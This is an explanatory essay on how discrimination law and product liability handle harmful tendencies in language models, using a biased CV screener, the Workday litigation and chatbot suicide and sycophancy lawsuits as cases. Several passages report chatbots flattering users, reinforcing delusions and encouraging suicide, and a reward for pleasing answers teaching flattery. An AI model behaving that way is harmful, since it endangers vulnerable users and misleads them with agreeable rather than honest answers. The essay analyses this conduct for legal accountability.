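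Explanations that cite a model's preferences are more open to objection. If a rejected applicant asks what happened and is told that "the screener prefers group A," she learns that a pattern of favoring that group may have counted against her, but not where the pattern came from. The answer would be misleading if it suggested that the screener had weighed her merits and decided against her.

None of the objections prevents engineers from correcting a model, and the appeal to training history helps them do it. Engineers who know that a gap came from old hiring records, or from a badly designed reward, know where to start. They also need to check for side effects. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that, on a task unrelated to the test of the beliefs themselves, models trained to believe they were worthless were about 7 to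 15 percentage points less likely to state a need of their own than models trained to believe they were worthy. Mental language may help engineers work out where else to look for such effects.

The role-play results also help in deciding how to correct a leaning. If the vendor's instructions produced it, changing them may be enough, but if training changed what the model represents internally, new instructions may only hide the problem. Marks and colleagues recommend adding examples of admirable AI characters to the training data, which would aim to change the character rather than correct one answer at a time.

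Blame is the hardest of these uses to defend. Tracing a model's bias to its training doesn't by itself rule out blame, since people also acquire prejudices from their upbringing and we still blame them for acting unfairly. We do so partly because they can recognise a reason to act differently and answer for what they did. Keshet argues that language models can do neither, and Grzankowski and colleagues, who are much more willing to attribute beliefs and desires, still count moral agency among the demanding states. Blaming the screener is therefore hard to justify at present. Its training history may still show who chose the old hiring records and whether anyone checked them before the vendor sold the product.

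## How does discrimination law judge a disparity without proof of intent?

An American employer can break discrimination law without meaning to harm anyone. The main statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, bans job discrimination because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and it allows two kinds of claim. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, as when a manager rejects every application from a woman, and the claimant generally has to prove that the employer intended it. Disparate impact means that an apparently neutral practice harms a protected group without adequate justification. For this claim, the claimant has to prove the harm but not intent.

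### The power company's test

The doctrine of disparate impact comes from the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* Duke Power had made a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test a condition of employment. These requirements excluded Black people disproportionately, and neither had much to do with how well people did the work. The lower courts had found that Duke Power did not intend to discriminate. The Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway, because Congress had directed Title VII at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

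The finding about intent was controversial, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that argues for narrowing the doctrine. Duke Power had rigidly segregated its jobs by race, and it introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. The company may well have meant to discriminate, but the Court's ruling didn't depend on whether it did, or on whether the test itself preferred white people.

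A gap in a company's workforce is not enough by itself. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), non-white workers held most of the cannery jobs at an Alaskan salmon company and white workers held most of the others. The Supreme Court required the claimants to identify the particular practice that had caused this. Two years later, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII. It kept that requirement but, unlike the Court, made the employer prove its justification. A case now has three steps:

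1. The claimant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

The statute also allows a court to treat a whole decision process as one practice if claimants show that its elements can't be separated for analysis. This could help claimants when the screener is a language model, because they could challenge its recommendations as a whole without finding out which of its billions of weights turned a "yes" into a "no".

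### Two tests for the size of a gap

In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which were still in force in June 2026. Their four-fifths guideline compares each group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact.

Suppose groups A and B are racial groups. The screener recommended 60 per cent of group A and 42 per cent of group B, a ratio of 0.70, which is below the guideline of 0.80. To meet the guideline, it would have to recommend 60 more people from group B, or 480 instead of 420. Equal rates would require 180 more, so a vendor that aimed only to satisfy the guideline could leave two thirds of the gap in place.

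A second test asks how easily chance could have produced the gap. It divides the gap by the amount that such gaps typically vary from one sample to another:

z = (pA − pB) / √(p(1 − p)(1/nA + 1/nB))

Here *pA* and *pB* are the two groups' rates, *nA* and *nB* are their numbers of applicants, and *p* is the combined rate, 51 per cent. For the screener, 0.18 divided by 0.0224 gives a *z* of about 8. If the screener treated both groups alike, *z* would fall outside −2 to 2 only about one time in twenty, and would practically never reach 8. Courts have often regarded a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as too large to be due to chance.

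The two tests can disagree, as they do in the second and third of these cases:

| Applicants in each group | Group A's rate | Group B's rate | Ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 42% | 0.70 | 8.0 |
| 50 | 60% | 42% | 0.70 | 1.8 |
| 100,000 | 50% | 47% | 0.94 | 13.4 |

A small employer with 50 applicants from each group fails the four-fifths test, although chance would produce a gap at least that wide about 7 per cent of the time. A vendor with 100,000 applicants from each group passes comfortably, although 3,000 fewer people from group B get through and chance can't explain the difference. The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. Selection rates of 3 and 2 per cent fail the test with a gap of one percentage point, while rates of 90 and 75 per cent pass with a gap of fifteen.

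Neither test can prove a violation, because both are evidence only for the first step, before the employer gives its reasons. They may not be enough even for that step, since the gap could be explained by a licence that the job requires if fewer people in a real group B held one. A *z* of 1.8 doesn't show that the small employer complied with the law, because 50 people from each group are too few to tell.

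Tests with paired CVs could add to this evidence. They would help to show whether the screener could have caused the gap, though they wouldn't show what happened to the 100 real applicants.

### Justifying the screener

At the second step, the employer has to show that the screener's recommendations are related to the job. The usual evidence is a validation study, which checks whether people who score well on a test also do the work well. This is hard to check because the employer sees only the work of the people it hired.

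If the gap comes from group A's more confident writing style, a company hiring people to write to its customers might be able to show that the style matters for the job, but a company hiring warehouse staff probably couldn't. The screener's speed and low cost would not make it job-related, because drawing lots is even faster and cheaper and has nothing to do with the job.

If the employer justifies the screener, the claimants can still propose an alternative. With a language model, this could mean hiding names, rewriting the instructions or letting the model reason before it answers, whereas in Duke Power's time it might have meant designing a new examination. The claimants' expert could run the same 2,000 CVs through the changed version and count the results. If the changed version picked equally able people and reduced the gap from 18 points to 4, the employer would have little reason to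 refuse it.

But the claimants may not be able to get the evidence. In the lawsuit against Workday, a magistrate judge ruled on 29 May 2026 that the company could withhold its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. A company can therefore test its software for bias and still keep the results from the people who say the software harmed them.

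### Workday in court

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023 after employers that used its software had rejected him more than 100 times. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims continue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Some rejections had arrived outside business hours and within an hour of his applying. Their timing and number, along with his allegation that Workday had trained its systems on biased data, made it plausible that an algorithm was rejecting him for something other than his qualifications.

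Workday replied that it only supplies software and that its customers do the hiring. Lin agreed that it was not an employment agency, but held that it could be liable as the employers' agent. According to Mondaq, the decision distinguishes Workday's tools from spreadsheets and email, to which employers delegate no responsibility. Workday's tools allegedly do a traditional part of hiring by rejecting some candidates and recommending others. Lin also imagined a vendor that secretly built its software to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using it would not know, so the law needs a way to hold the vendor liable.

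In a passage quoted by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, Lin wrote that an "artificial distinction" between software and human decision-makers could gut modern discrimination law. Her argument is about what the software does, and it doesn't claim that software has a mind. A program that does a recruiter's job can cause the same harm as a recruiter, and the defendant is still Workday.

Lin's rulings in 2026 mostly favoured the claimants. On 6 March she held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute. Workday had argued that they can't, partly because Congress had considered but not passed an amendment expressly allowing such claims. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing considered this a weak argument against decades of court and agency decisions. But two federal appeals courts have agreed with Workday's position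 in other cases, as HR Dive notes, so a higher court could still disagree with Lin.

On 22 June Lin ruled that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, stress that under this law an agent is liable for its own conduct, so claimants don't have to prove that a customer broke the law before Workday can be held liable. Lin also allowed a claim that the software detects signs of illness, such as medical leave, and screens people out because of them. The proposed class action can go ahead, but she has not yet decided whether the claimants can sue as a class.

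She will consider that at a hearing on 9 March 2027, along with a motion Workday filed on 10 November 2026 to decertify the group bringing the age claim. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue that claim together, and more than 15,000 have joined. Decertification would leave each member to sue alone. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company says that for the overwhelming majority of members there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored them.

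Workday also points out that the claimants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it looks, because applicants could report the same outcomes even if the features hurt their chances. Suppose employers without the features reject 95 per cent of older applicants and those with them reject 97 per cent. Almost all applicants would report the same outcome from both groups, although the features had cut their chance of success from 5 per cent to 3 per cent. An expert would have to compare rejection rates rather than individual experiences to detect this.

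The claimants have a more serious problem with their data. Workday says that the records it had to hand over contain no ages, that the claimants' expert therefore did not analyse age, and that the expert gave no opinion on causation. Without ages, nobody can calculate the four-fifths ratio or a *z*. Graduation dates might serve as a stand-in. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) mentions an earlier case against Google in which the parties had to work out how to use them this way, though only to decide whom to notify.

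No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminates, and the company denies that it does. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) quotes the company's statement that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". If true, that would be a good answer to a charge of disparate treatment, but it doesn't answer a charge of disparate impact, because Duke Power's intelligence test didn't look at race either. Workday also says that it tests its tools for harm to protected groups, which is more relevant, but it has withheld those tests from the claimants.

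### What the word "value" adds

Disparate impact comes close to the view that only effects matter. A case involves identifying a practice, establishing who must answer for it and deciding whether there is a good reason for the harm. None of these steps depends on whether the tool has a preference. Claimants who insisted that the screener has "values" could even damage their case, because the employer's lawyers could then argue at length about whether software can have any.

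The comparison with Duke Power is imperfect. An intelligence test is the same wherever an employer uses it, while a language model can behave differently under different instructions, and its developer may replace it every few months. Someone therefore has to decide whether the "practice" is the trained model, the vendor's product or one employer's settings.

Workday and the claimants disagree about whether the use of its AI tools counts as a single policy. In the 2025 order, Judge Lin accepted for now that using Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants did. All the claims therefore shared the question of whether that policy had a disparate impact on people over 40, however much weight each employer gave the recommendations. Workday now says the case involves three features, built by two companies, trained on different data and configured by each customer for itself. If Workday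 is right, a disparity at one employer may be little evidence of one at another.

Attributing a preference could be useful here. If an audit found that one trained model favoured younger applicants under many employers' instructions and in several kinds of task, an auditor could call that a quasi-value of the model, and this would be a reason to hear the claims together. But the evidence in court would be the repeated output disparity, and the claimants would not have to prove that "quasi-value" is the right term.

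### When the model responds to race itself

Some disparities are hard to describe as the effect of a neutral practice. Several of the hiring audits changed only the name at the top of a CV, and some models then changed their answer. If a recruiter changed their answer because of the name, most people would call it disparate treatment.

Three versions of the screener show the difference. In one, a programmer wrote a line of code that subtracts ten points from everyone in group B. This is an openly racial rule, and the employer could not defend it by denying any ill will toward group B. In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991), which concerned a battery maker that barred fertile women from jobs involving lead, the Supreme Court held that a policy can be openly discriminatory without malice.

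In another version, the model has learned to mark down names common in group B. The effect on the applicant is the same as under the written rule. The name makes the difference between a "yes" and a "no", which is the kind of causal link that "because of" in Title VII ordinarily requires. But nobody adopted the rule, and perhaps nobody knows it exists. In the third version, the model has learned to favour confident writing, which looks much more like Duke Power's test.

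A court's choice between the two doctrines affects which defenses an employer can use and what a claimant can recover. Business necessity is no defense to intentional discrimination, so a validation study would no longer help the employer. Under Title VII, victims of intentional discrimination can also recover compensatory and punitive damages, while a disparate-impact claim can win only remedies such as back pay and an order to change the practice. Claimants therefore have good reason to describe a disparity as a preference, and defendants to describe it as a statistical accident.

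The middle version is the hardest to classify because it works like disparate treatment but came about like disparate impact. It looks more like treatment if an auditor tells the employer about the names and the employer keeps using the screener, but knowledge is not the same as purpose. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court distinguished choosing a policy because it will harm a group from choosing it in spite of that harm. Most employers that kept the screener would probably do so to save money. A court might still be able to attribute the intent to someone, but Lin's dismissal of the intentional claims against Workday suggests that this would not be easy.

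### The fear of quotas

Critics of disparate impact liability argue that it encourages the discrimination that Title VII forbids, because an employer liable for unequal results has an incentive to equalise them, and the simplest way is to choose people by race.

New Haven, Connecticut, used an exam to decide which firefighters to consider for promotion. White firefighters did better than the others, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment of the firefighters who had done well. A city could throw out results for this reason only if it had a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking that it would otherwise be liable, and New Haven didn't have one.

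In a separate opinion, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that disparate impact puts a "racial thumb on the scales". He predicted that the Court would eventually have to decide whether the doctrine is compatible with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The Office of Legal Counsel agrees with him and adds that nearly every hiring practice affects some protected group more than another, so employers are constantly under pressure to consider race.

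Defenders of the doctrine can reply that an unequal result is only the start of a case. An employer can keep a job-related test that produces unequal results unless someone finds an alternative that works as well with less disparity. Title VII also doesn't require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance, and *Ricci* shows that courts will hold an employer liable for going too far to correct one, so the lawful remedy is to improve the practice that causes it.

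This reply is strong in principle but weaker for an employer that can't afford to validate its tests. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" requirements for documenting one type of validation study under the Uniform Guidelines. A small company might well find it cheaper to monitor its numbers and quietly adjust them. But the objection is a prediction about incentives, so its strength depends on how many employers actually do this.

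Software is often easier to fix without counting people by race. If names affect the screener's scores, the vendor can remove them and apply the same rule to everyone. If the vendor instead raised group B's scores until the two rates matched, it would be doing what the critics fear. Timing also matters. The Court said in *Ricci* that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. A vendor that compares several versions of its screener before releasing one is therefore in a much better position than an employer that sees the results and then rejects the people who passed.

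### The federal retreat and the states

The federal government now sides with the critics. President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 in April 2025. According to Chang (2026) in the *Stanford Law Review Online*, section 2 makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability, and section 4 requires agencies to give its enforcement a low priority, including under Title VII. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had supported Mobley earlier in his case. The AI guidance it cited then has since disappeared, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

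On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel went further and told the EEOC that the agency's disparate-impact rules were unconstitutional. The Office would keep the doctrine only as a way to "smoke out" practices that probably conceal intentional discrimination. Employers would only have to show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Claimants would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, and that an alternative would work just as well without costing more. The Justice Department's announcement listed aptitude tests and criminal-background checks among the tools businesses could use without fear.

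This reading would change the outcome for the screener. An employer could argue that sorting CVs by writing style is a reasonable way to handle thousands of applications, and the claimants would struggle to prove otherwise. They would have a better chance if the screener reacted to names, which have no plausible connection with the ability to do a job. But if the doctrine exists only to expose hidden motives, they might still lose, because there may have been none. Courts would again have to ask about intent, which *Griggs* had made unnecessary, in the kind of case where that question is hardest to answer.

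The opinion carries weight inside the federal government but doesn't bind the courts. It doesn't amend Title VII or end private or state claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). It also doesn't address age discrimination, so it doesn't directly affect the 15,000 people in the age claim against Workday. In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general said in joint guidance that the doctrine is still valid under federal and state law (Mills, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, 2026).

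Several states have also passed laws on AI in hiring. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act through HB 3773, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions, or from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. An applicant there doesn't have to prove intent on the part of the employer or the model.

In 2024, Colorado passed SB 24-205, which was to require developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect with SB 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the original start date without the postponement and describes "reasonable care" as the current standard. That phrase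 comes from the 2024 act, and the replacement may not have kept the duty.

Connecticut's governor signed SB 5 on 27 May 2026. (Mills's earlier article gives it Colorado's bill number.) Since 1 October 2026, the law has barred employers from defending themselves against a discrimination claim by saying that they used an automated system. From October 2027, it will also require them to tell applicants more about such systems, including their purpose and the kinds of data they use.

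The Connecticut rule stops employers from blaming a program for discrimination, but the claimant must still prove that discrimination occurred. That excuse never helped much in disparate-impact cases, since Duke Power could not have escaped liability by blaming its test. It might have been more useful to an employer that borrowed the deflationists' argument and said that a program without intentions can't discriminate. In Connecticut, an employer can still be liable for the results even if the deflationists are right about language models.

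The state's human rights commission may take an employer's anti-bias testing into account, but testing doesn't guarantee protection. An employer that wants credit for its tests will presumably have to disclose them, which gives it a reason not to rely on the kind of privilege that Workday used.

New York City has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. The audits report selection rates as ratios, much as the four-fifths guideline does, but the city sets no minimum ratio. In December 2025 the state comptroller found enforcement "ineffective" because officials had misdirected complaints and only skimmed the audits that employers published. According to Mills, the city has since begun its own investigations and issued its first real fines.

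### Indirect discrimination in Europe

European Union law has a doctrine similar to disparate impact, called indirect discrimination. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, it occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The employer can justify the practice by showing that it has a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. The directive sets no four-fifths ratio, and the word "would" allows a claim before a company's statistics show the harm.

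The employer's task is harder than under the American government's new reading, because it must show that the practice is necessary, not merely convenient. If the vendor could remove names from CVs without making the screener any worse, the employer would struggle to show that it needed the version with names. In the United States, the claimant has to prove that such an alternative exists.

European law also differs on the screener that reacts to names. Direct discrimination, its counterpart to disparate treatment, means treating someone less favourably on the ground of race, and it requires no proof of intent. An applicant who could show that a name associated with group B turned a "yes" into a "no" might therefore have a claim. Apart from narrow exceptions, neither good faith nor a validation study would be a defence.

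## When is a harmful tendency a product defect?

Product liability law makes a company pay when a defect in something it sells injures someone. A car that tends to roll over on sharp bends can be defective even though it has no desires. In recent lawsuits, claimants have made a similar argument about chatbots that draw teenagers into romances or encourage people's delusions. If the claimants are right, courts can hold a company responsible for a language model's harmful tendency without deciding whether the model has values.

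### Three kinds of defect

American courts developed product liability law for mass-produced goods, whose buyers couldn't inspect the factory or bargain with its owner. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, an essay on California law, traces the main argument to an opinion by Justice Roger Traynor in a case against a Coca-Cola bottler. Traynor wrote that manufacturers can guard against hazards that the public can't, and can insure against them as a cost of doing business. He concluded that an injured person should not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

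The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarised the modern rules in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, like a bottle with a crack in the glass. The company is liable even if it took every possible care. A design defect is a flaw in the plan, so every unit has it. A product has a warning defect if the company fails to tell people about a foreseeable risk that reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced.

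The CV screener's gap looks most like a design defect, because every copy of the program has the same weights. Random sampling doesn't change this, because it is part of the design. If the developer had published a rule that the model must treat groups alike, a claimant could try to call the gap a manufacturing defect, since the trained model departs from the rule. That would help the claimant greatly, because the developer could not then defend itself by showing that it had taken care. But most badly designed products depart from what their makers hoped for, so the argument would turn most design defects into manufacturing defects.

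A warning would do little good here. The vendor could tell employers that the screener favours group A, but applicants would probably never see the warning, and most could not avoid the risk even if they did.

### Expectations, costs and benefits

Courts use two main tests for a design defect, and California recognises both. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide argue that ChatGPT fails this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The test works best when people know roughly how safe a product should be. Consumers expect a chatbot not to encourage suicide, but few have a settled idea of how often it should agree with them.

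The other test weighs a design's risks against its benefits, or "utility". Under section 2(b) of the *Restatement*, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The claimant must normally show that such an alternative existed. California is more generous to claimants. Once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

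Suppose a chatbot tends to agree with users who say they want to stop taking their medicine. Its maker could expect this to cause 100 injuries at an average cost of $50,000 each, or $5 million in all. Retraining the model would cost $2 million and cut the number of injuries to 20, leaving $1 million of expected harm. A change like this is worth making if:

Cost of the change < expected harm before − expected harm after

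The retraining prevents $4 million of harm, twice what it costs, so leaving it out would be strong evidence of a design defect. Other changes might not pass:

| Change | Cost | Harm it prevents | Worth making? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | $2 million | $4 million | Yes |
| A further change that cuts the remaining harm from $1 million to $200,000 | $2 million | $0.8 million | No |
| Retraining that also makes the chatbot worth $3 million less to its users | $5 million | $4 million | No |

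If the company only retrains the model, the 20 people the model still injures may have no claim for defective design, even though the same tendency harmed them. Usefulness can also decide a case. A model that has learned never to agree that someone should stop taking a medicine might also refuse to answer sensible questions about side effects. Real cases seldom have such clear figures, and juries weigh risks and benefits by judgement rather than calculation.

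The calculation is the same whether the chatbot wants to please its users or has merely learned to produce agreeable text, because in either case it causes 100 injuries and retraining prevents 80 of them. The tendency is a property of the product, like the car's tendency to roll over. Gervais and Nay reach a similar conclusion in *The Phantom Agent*, as part of a wider theory of legal intent. They argue that courts now examine whether a company built a system in a way that made the harm predictable, not whether its code "thought" about the harm.

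The maker's choices may also explain the tendency. Rewarding a chatbot for pleasing answers could teach it to flatter users, much as OpenAI's reward for playful language led its models to mention goblins. A claimant could then propose a different reward as the alternative design.

### Dogs and tigers

Courts faced a similar problem long before computers, because animals do harm that their keepers never chose. Under the traditional American rule, a dog's keeper is liable without proof of carelessness if the keeper knew, or had reason to know, that the dog had an unusually dangerous tendency, and that tendency caused the injury. Lawyers call this the "one-bite rule" because a first bite usually puts the keeper on notice. A tiger's keeper is liable even without such notice, because everyone knows that tigers are dangerous.

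The animal's motive is irrelevant to liability. Dogs almost certainly have desires, but courts don't need to find out what they are. In *Collier v. Zambito* (2004), New York's highest court explained that behaviour that puts others at risk can count as a vicious propensity even if most people wouldn't call it ferocious. A large dog that knocks visitors over may only want to play, but a keeper who knows about the habit can still be liable.

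If a similar rule covered the screener, the vendor would become responsible once an audit had revealed the leaning towards group A. A vendor might then avoid auditing its product. A court could answer that hiring audits have made the risk so well known that every vendor has reason to check, which would treat language models more like tigers than dogs. But the audits have produced conflicting results about which groups models favour, and some have found almost no bias, so the reputation of models in general is a poor guide to any one product. Some states have solved the problem for dog bites by making owners liable for the first bite too.

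Product law can require more of a vendor than animal law requires of a keeper, because a vendor can often change the screener's tendency itself, whereas a keeper can fence in or muzzle a dog but can't redesign it. Under the risk-utility test, a vendor's failure to change the tendency can count against it even if nobody has complained before.

### From mushroom books to chatbots

These tests apply only if a court accepts that the software is a product. That was long doubtful, because courts don't treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide what to eat. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable for the book's contents. According to Gervais and Nay, courts traditionally treated software as information or as a service, so claimants had to prove that someone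 had been negligent.

Apps made that position harder to maintain. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the same appeals court let bereaved parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed users' speed and, they said, encouraged dangerous driving. They objected to how the feature worked, not to what anyone had written. In 2022, a Florida court held that Lyft's app was a product in a case where the claimant said the app had distracted a driver and caused a crash.

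The best-known ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had become deeply attached to characters on Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional personalities. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the app was a service rather than a product and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims.

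Conway separated complaints about content, such as the characters' sexual messages and remarks about suicide, from complaints about design. The design complaints were that the app didn't confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. She held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from "ideas or expressions" within it. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

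She was also "not prepared to hold", at that stage, that the characters' output was speech. She drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a language model selects which posts to remove from a website. A company that insists nobody chose what its model wrote may therefore find it harder to defend the words as protected speech.

The ruling was preliminary. Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and the case settled before anyone had to prove them. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the product question remained open, although Conway did answer it for the design claims. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, says the ruling confirms that courts are extending a design-centred approach from social media to AI. Goldman, in *Addiction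 Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, was warier and thought early wins like this one might offer claimants "false hope".

Conway's distinction between design and content is hard to apply to a model's tendencies. An age check is clearly part of the design, but a habit of flattery exists only in the sentences the model writes. One sensible solution would be to treat a single remark as content and a tendency that recurs across thousands of conversations as design.

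The people suing OpenAI may need a solution of this kind. In February 2026 the California Superior Court coordinated twelve cases in which claimants blame ChatGPT's "sycophantic design" for reinforcing delusions and endorsing suicidal thoughts, National Law Review reports. The coordinated cases are titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), but they did not begin with a finding that ChatGPT is a product, and OpenAI still denies that it is one. OpenAI makes that argument in asking a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

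California's courts also disagree about whether social media platforms are products. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. The jury never considered the product claims, because the court had held that social media platforms are intangible services and that people use them too differently for either design test to work. In a case against Snapchat, another California court called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the product claims continue. SCOCAblog prefers the second approach because users see different posts but the same design features. The verdict against Meta and YouTube shows, however, that claimants who can prove negligence can win without settling the classification.

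A lawsuit can avoid the question of whether an AI system is a product by accusing the company of misleading its customers, since a company can do that whether it sells a product or a service. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety.

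The screener might be harder to classify than a chatbot. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that a tool for estimating defendants' risk was not a product. Gervais and Nay attribute the contrast with *Garcia* partly to the audience, since the risk tool advised judges while Character.AI's app was offered to the general public. The screener is also a tool for professionals, but it does more than advise them if it rejects applicants automatically.

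### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) includes software in its definition of a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from the 9 December in the original text. Its preamble, in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), treats AI systems as products even if they run in the cloud, and their developers as manufacturers. Information does not count as a product, so the directive does not cover the contents of an e-book.

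A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account any ability the product has to keep learning after release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes. A warning alone does not make an otherwise defective product safe.

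Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by proving that a defect probably arose after they released the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, as long as the product is still under their control. The ability to send updates counts as control, so the makers of most chatbots will probably remain responsible for changes after release. Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. That could matter for language models, whose tendencies are hard to predict, but a manufacturer can't rely on it merely because it never looked for the defect.

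The directive also helps claimants with evidence. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product is defective if the company does not. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely for the court to presume it. The company can rebut either presumption. Rules like these might have helped the claimants against Workday, but the directive also requires courts to consider legal privilege, which Workday used to withhold its bias tests.

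Rejected job applicants will gain little from the directive. It provides compensation for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of private data. Its preamble states that discrimination and pure economic loss should not by themselves trigger liability. Someone who loses only a job opportunity would have to rely on Europe's equality laws instead.

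### Proposals in Congress

The United States has no federal equivalent. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let people bring federal claims over defective designs and inadequate warnings. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis had proposed three months earlier, would instead shield developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided that the developers publish enough about how the systems work.

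More recently, senators from both parties have called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that they want to give companies a stronger incentive to combat cyberattacks by rogue AI agents. By early December 2026 none of these proposals had become law, so product claims against AI companies still depend mainly on state law and how each court interprets it.

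### Unfair but not unsafe

American product liability also deals mainly with injuries to people and damage to property. This is an obstacle for rejected job applicants, because a lost job opportunity is usually a purely economic loss. Their claims wouldn't fail just because they aren't the vendor's customers, since courts have long allowed claims by foreseeable bystanders.

Some disparities do cause physical harm, and product law suits them much better. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, tend to read too high for people with dark skin. If a hospital's AI system similarly underestimated how ill patients from group B were, those harmed could sue over their injuries without proving discrimination, at least if the court accepted the system as a product.

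Even if lost interviews counted as injuries, individual applicants would struggle to prove that the gap had caused theirs. The screener rejected 580 people from group B, 180 more than it would have at group A's rate. For any one of them, the chance that the gap explains the rejection is:

180 / 580 = 31%

A civil claimant usually has to show that their claim is more likely true than not. On these statistics alone, all 580 would lose, although together they missed 180 interviews. Group B's rejection rate would have to exceed 80 per cent, double group A's, for the probability to pass one half.

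An expert could repeat the auditors' name swap on one applicant's own CV, many times if the screener's answers vary, which would be impossible with a polluted river. The test is much harder if the screener responds to a writing style that runs through the whole CV.

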